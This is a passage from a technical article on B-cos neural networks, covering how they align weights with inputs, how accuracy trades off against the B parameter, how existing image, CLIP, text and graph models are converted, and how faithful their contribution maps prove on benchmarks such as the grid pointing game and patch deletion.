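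Böhle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Raising T from 10 to 1,000 improved the maps by their measures and lowered accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%. But CoDA-Nets took much longer to train than ordinary networks, and they had no results for the full ImageNet. A CoDA-Net reached 76.5% accuracy on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### The B-cos transform

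The B-cos transform, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, is simpler. Each unit has a fixed list of trained weights w, as in an ordinary network, and the input changes only their length:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos|^B × sign(cos)

Here cos is the cosine between x and w, and B is a number of at least 1 that the designers choose. If ŵ is w rescaled to a length of 1, the same formula becomes

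B-cos(x; w) = (|cos|^(B−1) × ŵ) · x

The expression in brackets is the list of dynamic weights. With B = 1, the unit is linear. With B = 2 and a positive cosine, the output is (ŵ · x)²/‖x‖, the function that the previous section split in four ways. The B-cos map is the split obtained by freezing the cosine.

The choice of method matters less when the weights align well with the input. At (3, 4), where the earlier example's weights of (0.6, 0.8) are perfectly aligned, freezing, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from zero and the squared-value split all give contributions of 1.8 and 3.2, while Shapley values give 1.76 and 3.24. At (2, 1), by contrast, the share of x₁ ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the method. The agreement with the squared-value split at (3, 4) is harmless, because the unit reaches this alignment only for inputs that match its pattern.

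A higher B weakens the response to inputs that match poorly. The table shows the output as a percentage of its maximum, ‖x‖.

| Angle between weights and input | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 30° | 87% | 75% | 70% |
| 60° | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 80° | 17% | 3% | 1% |

Böhle and colleagues removed biases, batch normalisation, ReLU and max pooling from their networks to keep the split exact and preserve the pressure on weights to align with the input. Batch normalisation adds constants and also rescales each unit's outputs to a standard spread, which would amplify the weak signal of a badly aligned unit. The network doesn't need ReLU because the B-cos transform is itself nonlinear when B is above 1. Most of the 2022 networks used MaxOut, which computes two B-cos transforms for each unit and passes on the larger result. This keeps the split exact, and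 at least one of the two weight lists still has to match the input to produce a strong signal.

### Two classes in a plane

Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect of B with two classification problems in two dimensions. The class to be recognised is in the same place in both problems, but the other class is in a different place in each. With B = 1, the best weights differ greatly between the problems because they depend on the boundary between the classes. At the highest B, the best weights are the same in both problems and point at the class to be recognised.

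A simplified calculation shows the same shift. Suppose the class the unit should recognise lies at 60°, the other class lies at either 30° or 90°, and all inputs have the same length. We choose the weights that maximise the difference between the unit's outputs for the two classes.

| B | Best direction, other class at 30° | Best direction, other class at 90° | Distance from the class at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
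| 1 | 135° | −15° | 75° |
| 2 | 90° | 30° | 30° |
| 10 | 65.5° | 54.5° | 5.5° |

The linear unit's weights point far from the class they detect. They represent how this class differs from one particular alternative, so a picture of them need not resemble the class. With B = 10, the weights nearly match the class wherever the alternative lies. With B = 2, the value in most B-cos image classifiers, they still point somewhat away from the alternative, but less so when the two classes are less alike. When the classes are 60° apart, the weights are only 15° from the class they detect.

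For B above 1, a second solution works equally well. With B = 10 and the other class at 30°, weights at 204.5° give the same difference between the outputs. These weights point almost directly away from the other class, so its output is large and negative, while the output for the class to be recognised is near zero. The unit then recognises one class by the absence of the other. The B-cos formula allows this, so the training loss has to discourage it.

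### Why training should align the weights

No unit's output can exceed the length of its input, so a deep network's output has a maximum that does not depend on the trained weights. The network reaches this maximum only if every unit reaches its own, which requires every unit's weights to align with its input. The loss falls as the logit for the right class grows, so Böhle and colleagues conclude that training will align the weights in every layer with patterns typical of the class.

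However, a useful network cannot reach the maximum. For example, if the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B = 2, their outputs at x = (2, 1) are 1.789 and 0.447. A second-layer unit that aligns perfectly with these outputs produces 1.844. Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives dynamic weights of (0.868, 0.108) and contributions of 1.735 and 0.108.

The theoretical maximum for this network is 3.162. Both first-layer units would have to point along (2, 1) to reach it. They would then always give identical outputs, so the second would add no information. Distinguishing many patterns requires units that point in different directions, and no single input can align with all of them.

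The example also shows why the weights of a deep network can look like an object. The final weights are a sum of the first layer's patterns, and patterns that match the input well count more. The stronger pattern therefore dominates, and x₁ receives 94% of the output though it is only twice as large as x₂.

Trained networks operate far below their maximum output. With a high B, the signal faded from layer to layer until the outputs were zero, which would not have happened if most units had been well aligned. Böhle and colleagues compensated by multiplying every layer's output by a constant. For their CIFAR-10 network with B = 2, this constant was about 17.8, which raises the maximum by a factor of more than 10¹¹ over nine layers. They then divided the final output by only 100. Since a logit of 10 makes the loss almost zero, training stops far short of the maximum.

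The limit itself is therefore unlikely to align the weights. A more plausible cause is that better-aligned weights transmit a stronger signal than other weights of the same length, and that a higher B increases this advantage.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which extends the method to image generators, states that if B is much larger than 1 and a unit's output is not negligible, the cosine of the angle between its weights and its input must be close to 1 or −1. This is only loosely true for B = 2, where a unit still produces half its maximum output at 45° and about a tenth at 72°.

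The temperature T also controls alignment less reliably than the 2021 results suggested. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues chose it separately for each ImageNet network by testing which values gave good accuracy and stable training. For one of these networks, DenseNet-121, T was 0.001, which multiplies the output by 1,000. By the reasoning behind CoDA-Nets, this should have weakened the pressure to align, but the network's maps still scored well.

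### Large negative logits

Binary cross-entropy rewards a large positive logit for the right class and large negative logits for the wrong classes. A unit produces its most negative output when its weights point directly away from the input. Training can therefore favour weights that show the reverse of the pattern in the input.

The constant that Böhle and colleagues add to each logit reduces this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose there are ten classes and the contributions to each sum to zero. Raising the right class's logit can then reduce the loss by up to 2.30, but lowering the logits of all nine wrong classes can still reduce it by up to 0.95.

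Böhle and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks gave every class large positive contributions from the edges of the image, which are present in every photograph. The object then added negative contributions to the wrong classes. The edges served as a bias, although the designers had removed all bias terms. The maps were exact, but they highlighted the top edge of the image instead of the object. Subtracting the average map of all classes removed the shared part and made the object visible again.

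Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training, using the 1/C target described earlier for wrong classes. The weights for a wrong class should then be at right angles to the input instead of pointing away from it. The retrained network's maps concentrated on the object. A B-cos network's alignment with the object therefore depends on both the loss and the B-cos transform.

### Measured alignment

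Wang and colleagues measured alignment in their text classifiers by computing the cosine between inputs and weights in B-cos layers throughout the network for 100 texts from a hate speech dataset. Alignment was generally higher with B = 1.5 and B = 2.5 than with B = 1 or in an ordinary classifier. With B = 2.5, however, the best-aligned pairs of weights and inputs became even better aligned, while others became very poorly aligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that some weights had specialised so much in certain patterns that they no longer matched anything else.

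This specialisation lowered accuracy from 79.2% with B = 1.25 to 73.6% with B = 2.5, and the classifier relied more on single words. Of the test examples containing "black", 49% had the positive label. The ordinary classifier predicted this label for 53% of them, and the B-cos versions predicted it for 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Stronger alignment can thus make a classifier depend on fewer clues, including misleading ones.

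### Accuracy and computing time in 2022

On CIFAR-10, the nine-layer B-cos network with MaxOut reached an accuracy of 93.5% with B = 1, 93.8% with B = 1.25, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, reached 93.0%. The maps improved as B increased, but accuracy fell as B rose from 1.25 to 2.5. Without MaxOut, the B-cos network still reached 91.5% with B = 2, although the B-cos transform was then its only nonlinear step.

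For ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues compared four B-cos networks with ordinary versions that other researchers had trained.

| Network | Ordinary version | B-cos version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −1.1 |
| InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 |

Longer training with a better schedule brought the B-cos DenseNet-121 up to 74.4%, matching the ordinary version. This comparison slightly favours the B-cos network, because MaxOut doubles its size from 7.9 to 15.8 million trained parameters. A smaller MaxOut version, with 8.0 million, reached 73.2%, and a version without MaxOut reached 72.6%.

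The B-cos transform also has to compute the lengths of inputs and weights and rescale the result. In the 2022 implementation, this increased the time for training and classifying images by up to 60%. Böhle and colleagues expected optimised software to reduce the extra time.

### Normalisation and image transformers

The 2023 version brought normalisation layers back because they make deep networks easier to train. Böhle and colleagues removed the trained bias from every normalisation layer and the stored average that batch normalisation subtracts, because both add constants. Some other normalisation layers subtract an average computed from the current input, which is a linear operation and keeps the map exact. All the layers still divide by a measure of spread, which the map treats as fixed.

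To check whether the biases mattered, they trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with different types of normalisation. With batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits, so a map without them would have omitted most of the reason for the network's choice. With layer normalisation, which uses only the current input, the biases seemed to matter little.

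Bringing back normalisation also weakened the original argument for alignment. Batch normalisation after a B-cos layer divides the layer's output by its spread, which grows in proportion to the output. Arya and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by ten therefore does not change the normalised output. The fixed length of the weights no longer limits the signal, so it cannot explain why the maps are good. But a higher B still reduces a unit's response to poorly matching inputs relative to well-matching ones, even after normalisation.

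With normalisation, most of the B-cos networks needed neither ReLU nor MaxOut. After the standard 90 epochs of training (passes through all the training images), a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. The largest loss among the convolutional networks trained this way was 2.0 points. When Böhle and colleagues also removed the biases from the ordinary networks, the B-cos versions matched or beat most of them, which suggests that much of the loss came from removing biases and not from the B-cos transform. With 600 epochs of a more elaborate training programme, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, but the B-cos version of ConvNeXt-Tiny was 5.0 points less accurate than the ordinary one under the same programme.

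Böhle and colleagues also built B-cos versions of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence of tokens. Attention already fits the formula W(x)x if the attention weights are held fixed. Within each attention layer, they applied the B-cos transform only to the final step, which combines the results. Applying it to the queries, keys and values as well worked less well.

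The loss of accuracy depended on model size. The smallest B-cos vision transformer reached 60.0%, 10.3 points below an ordinary one with the same training, while the largest reached 75.1%, a loss of only 0.7 points. Adding four convolutional layers before the transformer raised the largest model's accuracy to 77.8%, 0.1 points below its ordinary counterpart, and made the maps more coherent. Böhle and colleagues suggest that, without these layers, the transformer mixes patches that look alike but belong to different objects.

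### Converting an existing network

Training a large network from scratch only to obtain better maps is expensive. Arya and colleagues therefore developed B-cosification, which converts an ordinary trained network into a B-cos network. They begin with changes that leave its outputs the same:

- They switch to six colour channels and split the original weights between them, as described earlier.
- They keep ReLU, which is a special case of MaxOut in which one of the two weight lists is all zeros.
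- They leave the weights at their original lengths, because the network has learned to use them.

The result is formally a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, and its maps are as hard to interpret as before. Arya and colleagues then set B to 2 and all biases to zero. This step does change the outputs, so they fine-tune the network for up to 90 epochs to recover its accuracy.

They also tried more gradual methods, such as raising B in small steps, letting the network learn its own B, or shrinking the biases during training. These worked about as well as changing everything at once, so they chose the simpler procedure. An abrupt change also lets the user stop training early, once accuracy and maps are good enough. After one epoch, the maps looked similar to those of networks that were B-cos from the start.

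The results for ResNet-18 show the effect of each change. The localisation score in the table is the average share of a class's positive contributions that falls on that class's photograph in a mosaic of nine.

| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuned without biases, B = 1 | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned with biases, B = 2 | 71.2% | 47.2% |
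| Fine-tuned without biases, B = 2 | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| B-cos network trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |

Neither change alone was enough for this network. In ResNet-50, however, raising B to 2 gave a localisation score of 92.6% with biases and 92.7% without them. The version with biases did not produce an exact map, so a high localisation score does not guarantee one.

Less obvious details can matter as much as B. When Arya and colleagues let the batch normalisation layers of the converted ResNet-18 subtract their stored averages again, localisation fell from 86.8% to 28.8%, but accuracy fell by only half a point, too little to reveal the problem. Removing ReLU lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and hardly changed localisation.

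Across twelve networks, conversion gave localisation scores similar to those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, and accuracy 2.5 points higher on average. It also reached the accuracy of the networks trained from scratch 5.2 times faster on average, not counting the original network's training, which the user does not have to repeat. The last column of the table shows the speed-up for seven of the networks. ViT stands for vision transformer, and v1 and v2 are two sets of trained weights for the same network.

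| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Original with equal extra training | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 3.1× |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 2.0× |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 9.0× |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 5.0× |
| ViT, smallest | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 9.0× |
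| ViT, largest | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 1.4× |
| ViT with convolutional layers, largest | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 77.6% | none |

Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals, but little of the improvement came from the conversion itself. The converted networks had been trained for up to 90 additional epochs. When Arya and colleagues gave the ordinary networks the same additional training, only ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were still more accurate in their converted form. The other ten converted networks were 0.2 to 2.8 points less accurate than their ordinary versions.

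The equal-training comparison also explains the large drop in accuracy for ResNet-50 v2, whose original weights came from a longer and more elaborate training programme. Fine-tuning the network in the simpler way lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 77.7% even without conversion, and conversion lowered it by only another 0.4 percentage points. When a user converts a strong network, the fine-tuning procedure may therefore reduce accuracy more than the B-cos transform does.

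In a further test on six vision transformers, Arya and colleagues did rescale all the weights to a length of 1. This raised the final accuracy of five of them, in one case from 76.0% to 78.0%. But several of them then took longer to catch up with the networks trained from scratch, probably because the rescaling disrupts more of what the original network had learned.

### Converting CLIP

Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, which can classify images into categories it was not specifically trained on by comparing each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a cow". They fine-tuned the converted network to reproduce the original's image embeddings. The original classified 60% of ImageNet images correctly in this way. The converted version reached 59% after fine-tuning on images from ImageNet and 52% after fine-tuning on CC3M, a collection of captioned images.

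Accuracy fell more on some specialised tasks, from 54% to 37% or less for distinguishing car models and from 58% to 38% for recognising handwritten digits. Conversion preserved much of CLIP's general ability, but a user who needs it for a particular task would have to test the converted model on that task.

A contribution map of the converted CLIP splits the similarity between an image and a description among the input features. These maps were often spread over much of the image. CLIP's last layer averages information from different image regions, so Arya and colleagues tried giving more weight to the regions that best matched the description. This made the maps much sharper, but partly because they now split the description's similarity to the new weighted average instead of to the average CLIP uses for classification.

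### Alignment without retraining

Conversion is based on the assumption that ordinary networks need new training before their weights align with the input. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reports instead that standard trained networks already show meaningful alignment. Its method changes only the backward pass that computes the weights, so the network's outputs stay the same. One change replaces on-off gates with softer ones to approximate the average of the dynamic weights over nearby inputs.

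Averaging the weights over nearby inputs takes much less computation than fine-tuning, and the results suggest that ordinary networks have learned patterns that their noisy maps obscure. But the averaged weights are generally not the ones that produced the output at the actual input, so their contributions need not sum to the logit. B-cos networks need special training, but the weights shown in their pictures are the ones that split the output exactly.

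## Tests of contribution maps as explanations

Maps from a B-cos network are convincing because the network's weights often look like the object in the photograph, but a convincing map can still describe the model badly. Researchers therefore score maps with several tests. These tests measure different things, and the same map sometimes scores well on one and badly on another.

### From a logit to a picture

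Suppose a B-cos network labels a photograph "goldfinch" and a user wants to know why. The user chooses the goldfinch logit and runs one backward pass from it, which gives that class's row of W(x). The row has six weights at every pixel, one for each colour channel. Multiplying them by the channel values gives six contributions. For a yellow pixel, the numbers might be:

| | Red | Green | Blue | 1 − red | 1 − green | 1 − blue |
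|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Contribution | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The contributions sum to 1.61, and a heatmap shows this total as a shade of red.

Böhle and colleagues instead compute the colours in their pictures from the weights, dividing each colour's weight by the sum of that weight and the weight of its negative. The pixel above gets 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for red, 0.83 for green and 0.13 for blue, which is again yellow. A pixel's opacity depends on the length of its weight vector, and only the 0.5% of pixels in the image with the longest vectors are fully opaque.

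The pictures omit every pixel whose contributions sum to a negative number, so a viewer cannot see the evidence against the class. Rescaling the weights also hides their size. If all six weights were ten times smaller, the pixel would contribute 0.161 instead of 1.61 but appear in the same yellow, only fainter. A user who wants to see how the logit adds up needs the full map.

The same steps explain any unit inside the network. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found units that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in many colours, sizes and poses. They checked a handful of units by hand on 100 images each, and each unit's explanations reliably highlighted the same kind of object. Several other units responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if only some classes have watermarked photographs.

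### The grid pointing game

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the network used. The grid pointing game, which produced the localisation scores in the previous section, avoids this problem by combining nine photographs of different classes into a 3×3 grid. The classifier processes the whole grid, and the score is the share of one class's positive contributions that falls on its own photograph. A map that spreads its positive contributions evenly scores 1/9, or about 11%, and one that places them all on the correct photograph scores 100%.

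Böhle and colleagues made 500 grids from photographs that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence. On all four of their ImageNet architectures, the B-cos maps came close to the best possible score. They scored higher than seven other explanation methods applied to the same networks, including Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. These methods did no better on the ordinary versions of the networks. The CoDA-Nets of 2021 had also outperformed existing attribution methods in quantitative tests by Böhle and colleagues. Converting ResNet-18 raised its score from 21.4% to 87.6%, which shows roughly how far ordinary ReLU networks fall behind.

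Before scoring, Böhle and colleagues smoothed the maps with a window of 15×15 pixels on ImageNet and 3×3 on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. They treated all the gradient-based methods in the same way. Smoothing matters because the score counts only positive values. Suppose every pixel in the right cell contributes 4, while the pixels in the other eight cells alternate between 5 and −4 like the squares of a chessboard. The positive values in each wrong cell average 2.5 per pixel, so the score is

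4 / (4 + 8 × 2.5) = 17%

Smoothing turns the chessboard into values close to 0.5, and the score becomes

4 / (4 + 8 × 0.5) = 50%

The contributions still have the same sum. The smoothed score is closer to the net contribution of each cell. However, it hides how noisy the map is and measures little of the fine detail that makes B-cos pictures attractive.

The game also counts contributions from the leaves behind the goldfinch as much as those from the bird itself, because both are in the same cell. A grid of nine photographs is unlike anything in the training data, and the photographs that are easiest for a network to classify may not be typical.

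A low score can also come from the network rather than the map. The game is based on the assumption that the logit for "goldfinch" depends only on the goldfinch's cell, but a network may also use the other eight, in which case a faithful map would score badly. For example, the two "bighorn" probes described earlier made identical predictions but had very different scores.

### Removing pixels in order

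Another common test removes pixels in the order of their contributions and records the output after each step. If the ranking is right, removing the most important pixels first should lower the output quickly, and removing the least important first should hardly change it. This test uses ordinary photographs and needs no assumption about which parts of the image the network should rely on.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, explain why the results of deleting parts of an image are hard to interpret. Photographs in the training data have no holes, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost information. Retraining the network on images with holes solves this problem, but each explanation method then needs its own retrained network, and the shape of the hole can reveal the class. For example,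 if a map highlights exactly the pixels that show a goldfinch, deleting them leaves a goldfinch-shaped hole.

The test is also unsuitable for comparing networks, because its result depends on how confident each network's outputs are. In a later study of vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues used only the 250 images that the network classified most confidently. Hesse and colleagues object that these images may not be representative of the rest.

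### Replacing the trained weights

Böhle and colleagues point out that explanation methods have often gained visual quality but lost faithfulness to the network. They cite a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which proposed checking a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map describes what the network has learned, it should change.

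The squared-value split described earlier fails this check. It depends on the weights only through the output, so the second map is a rescaled copy of the first.

Each contribution is the product of a weight and an input value, so a contribution map can show the shape of the input even when the network's weights are random. For example, if the background of a handwritten digit has the value 0, it contributes nothing whatever the weights are, and the outline of the digit remains visible. Comparing the weights instead of the contributions avoids this problem. The six-channel colour code reduces it, since no pixel has the value 0 in all its channels.

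The check can detect a map that ignores the weights, but it doesn't help in choosing between maps that use them differently. Freezing, Gradient × Input and Shapley values would all normally pass. Exactness doesn't help either, because the contributions in a bias-free network sum to the logit even if its weights are random.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed a benchmark that avoids most of the problems with removing pixels. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and measure how much the logit of the correct class falls. They add up the map's values in each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in the logit. A score of 1 means the sums and the falls put the patches in the same order, and a score near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

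Before the test, each network is fine-tuned for 30 epochs on images, half of which have one random patch missing. This trains the network to handle such images, and because the patch is chosen at random, its position contains no information about the class. The score uses only rankings, so it does not depend on the network's confidence.

This fine-tuning changes the ranking of the methods. Without it, Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer, scored 0.342, well ahead of the best version of Integrated Gradients at 0.261. With it, Grad-CAM scored 0.236, below Integrated Gradients at 0.255.

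Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results. All rows except the first two are for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33, its own map | 0.797 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, its own map | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, signs removed | 0.111 |
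| Gradient × Input, signs removed | 0.103 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.070 |

The B-cos map scores higher than every method applied to the ordinary network, and more than four times as high as Gradient × Input, its closest counterpart. But its correlation of 0.314 is still weak, which is surprising after the near-perfect results in the pointing game. Finding the right photograph among nine, as the pointing game requires, is much easier than ranking 16 patches of the same photograph, many of which show parts of the same bird.

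BagNet-33 does so well because it classifies small patches of the image separately and combines the results, so deleting one region hardly affects the evidence from the others. In this respect it resembles the linear spam filter, in which a feature's contribution equals its removal effect. After fine-tuning, BagNet-33's accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 75.8% for the B-cos network.

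Hesse and colleagues found the same trade-off across many networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower best scores. Deeper and wider ResNets scored worse than smaller ones, and a vision transformer scored worse than ResNet-50. Removing batch normalisation improved the scores of all the methods they tested, and removing the remaining biases improved almost all of them further. These two steps lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 75.1% and then to 73.3%. The B-cos network scored better than the ordinary ResNet-50 and was only 1.1 points less accurate.

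The benchmark also contradicts earlier advice to ignore the sign of a map's values. Removing the signs nearly halved the score of Integrated Gradients, although it slightly raised that of the much weaker Gradient × Input. Earlier studies had favoured unsigned maps because those studies computed the map once, on the intact image, and then removed many pixels. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every removal, the signed versions of Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did best. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters most for small changes to the image, while the size of the values matters most for large ones.

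For each photograph, Hesse and colleagues also deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell to 54.0% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and to 38.3% for the B-cos network. The B-cos network may therefore rely more heavily on single regions.

The rankings of the methods were similar with 4, 16 or 64 patches and with different ways of filling the deleted patch. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the benchmark is a weak test of fine detail. It also deletes only one patch at a time. If a network can recognise a goldfinch from either the head or the wing alone, deleting one of them would barely lower its output, and the test would count both as unimportant.

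### Maps of text classifiers

Wang and colleagues converted the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa into B-cos classifiers, with B = 1.5, for news topics, film review sentiment and hate speech. BERT's accuracy fell by about one or two points on news and hate speech and by 4.2 points on film reviews.

Three tests measure how well the maps explain the classifier's predictions. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens, as ranked by the map. Sufficiency is the average fall after keeping only those tokens, so a lower value is better. The third test adapts the pointing game to text by joining two passages from different classes and measuring the share of positive contributions that fall on the correct passage, which would be 50% by chance.

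The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, then the pointing score. Shapley sampling approximates Shapley values, and DecompX tracks each token's share of the output through the layers.

| Map | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, ordinary BERT | 15.3 / 45% | 18.3 / 49% | 19.2 / 47% |
| DecompX, ordinary BERT | 52.2 / 84% | 57.9 / 63% | 44.9 / 67% |
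| Shapley sampling, ordinary BERT | 44.0 / 83% | 58.3 / 71% | 44.9 / 67% |
| Gradient × Input, B-cos BERT | 26.9 / 48% | 61.7 / 53% | 44.9 / 54% |
| B-cos map, B-cos BERT | 64.2 / 88% | 75.3 / 70% | 59.7 / 78% |

The B-cos map is best in five of the six comparisons. Its sufficiency was negative on all three tasks, so the model was on average more confident with only the selected tokens than with the whole text. Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT was slightly better than the B-cos map in the pointing game on film reviews, and DecompX on ordinary RoBERTa scored 90.4% on news, compared with 86.6% for the B-cos map. These two results are exceptions to Wang and colleagues' description of B-cos maps as consistently more faithful than the alternatives.

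The last two rows are especially useful to compare because they use the same model. Both maps multiply the input by a list of weights, but Gradient × Input uses the true slopes, while the other map uses the frozen factors. The pointing score of Gradient × Input is close to chance on all three tasks, so the choice of what to freeze matters a lot in these models.

A further experiment on hate speech separates the effects of the conversion:

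| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, dynamic weights | 80.8% | 44.9 | 70.2% |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1 | 78.1% | 57.2 | 70.2% |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 78.6% | 59.7 | 77.6% |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5, ordinary cross-entropy | 79.0% | 49.2 | 79.2% |

Most of the gain in comprehensiveness already appears with B = 1, which puts no extra pressure on the weights to align. Raising B to 1.5 mainly improves the pointing score. Changing the training loss back to ordinary cross-entropy lowers comprehensiveness by more than 10 points but slightly improves the pointing score.

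Comprehensiveness measures changes in probability, and the loss affects how the model's logits translate into probabilities. Some of the advantage over ordinary BERT may therefore come from a different distribution of probabilities rather than a better ranking of the tokens. Hesse and colleagues raise this objection to comparing networks by gradual removal.

The tests also give conflicting results at high values of B. At B = 2.5, comprehensiveness fell to 27.1, while the pointing score stayed at about 77%. Wang and colleagues explain that only a few tokens at that setting have contributions clearly different from zero. These are usually in the right passage, but the order of the remaining tokens, on which comprehensiveness depends, means little.

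Wang and colleagues also asked five students of computer science or computational linguistics to judge maps for 50 short texts. Each text came with a B-cos map and three maps from other methods applied to ordinary BERT, in random order. The students rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could understand the model's reasoning and how closely it matched human reasoning. The B-cos maps received significantly higher ratings on both questions. However, the instructions defined a highly interpretable map as one that highlights relevant words and avoids distracting ones. Raters who follow this definition will prefer sparse maps, and they cannot tell whether the model ignored the other words.

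### Contributions of concepts

A map of pixels shows where the evidence is, but not what the network detected there. In one example from *FaCT*, a classifier mislabels a basketball photograph as volleyball, and the maps for the two classes do not make the reason clear.

*FaCT* inserts a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer of a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of patterns, called concepts, from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. Usually no more than 32 concepts are active at any position. The later layers receive only the rewritten activity.

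Because the autoencoder has no biases, each logit is still exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activity is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In the basketball photograph, concepts that seem to represent balls, jerseys and limbs contribute to both classes, which gives an understandable reason for the mistake. These explanations are exact only for the network with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder's output approximates the original activity, and using it lowers accuracy on ImageNet by up to 3 percentage points.

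To test the contributions, *FaCT* deletes concepts from the most to the least important and records the fall in the logit and in accuracy. Ranking concepts by their contributions produced a steeper fall than ranking them by two established measures of importance, one based on slopes and the other on random perturbations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perturbation method, which needs many runs of the network and, because there were so many concepts, was run with only an eighth of its usual number of sampling rounds.

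In the earlier layers, deleting just a few concepts ruined the network's accuracy. These concepts were active in every image and probably represent the layer's average activity. They act as a bias, like the image edges in some B-cos networks. Ranking by contribution still worked best when these concepts were exempt from deletion.

In one study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than single channels of a B-cos network. They saw the ten images that activated a concept most, with or without a map of the contributing pixels. For early-layer concepts that had been hard to interpret from the images alone, adding the maps raised the rating by about half a point out of 5. But some of this increase is expected by chance, because concepts chosen for their low ratings in one group of people tend to get higher ratings from another.

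Some concepts remained unclear even with a map. *FaCT* acknowledges that a faithful split into concepts does not guarantee that people can understand them.

### Finding a known motif in a graph

In some artificial datasets, the creators know which part of the input determines the label. Groß and colleagues used three such datasets to test B-cos graph networks in 2026. In the first, each graph is a random network with either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring attached, and the label is the attached shape. In the second, a benzene ring with two halogen atoms is attached to a larger molecule, and the label depends on the type of halogen and on the atoms' positions on the ring. The third consists of handwritten digits divided into small patches, and the relevant nodes are the patches that contain ink.

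If the motif has five nodes, the test takes the five nodes with the largest contributions. The score is the number of nodes in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If four of the five are correct, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

| Dataset | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Benzene with two halogens | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
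| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

GNNExplainer searches for the connections that most affect a trained network's prediction, and GSAT is a network that learns to select relevant parts of the graph. The B-cos maps score highest on all three datasets and take about a millisecond each, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients. They also score higher than the alternatives on the digits, even though position attributes in the empty corners add stray contributions.

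Groß and colleagues measured classification performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. On two chemistry datasets without known motifs, the B-cos networks scored 0.72 and 0.73, while ordinary graph networks scored 0.80 and 0.79. GSAT scored between them, at 0.78 and 0.75. On the digits, the B-cos network scored highest, at 0.93.

The results do not separate the quality of the maps from that of the networks, because Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer explained ordinary graph networks, not the B-cos ones. An ordinary network might reach the right label using different nodes, such as by distinguishing a house from a ring by only the three nodes of the roof. Even a perfectly faithful map would then rank only these three at the top, and if the next two nodes lay outside the motif, the score would be 3/7, or 0.43. Applying Integrated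 Gradients to the B-cos networks as well would have shown how much of the difference comes from the maps.

### Faithful by construction

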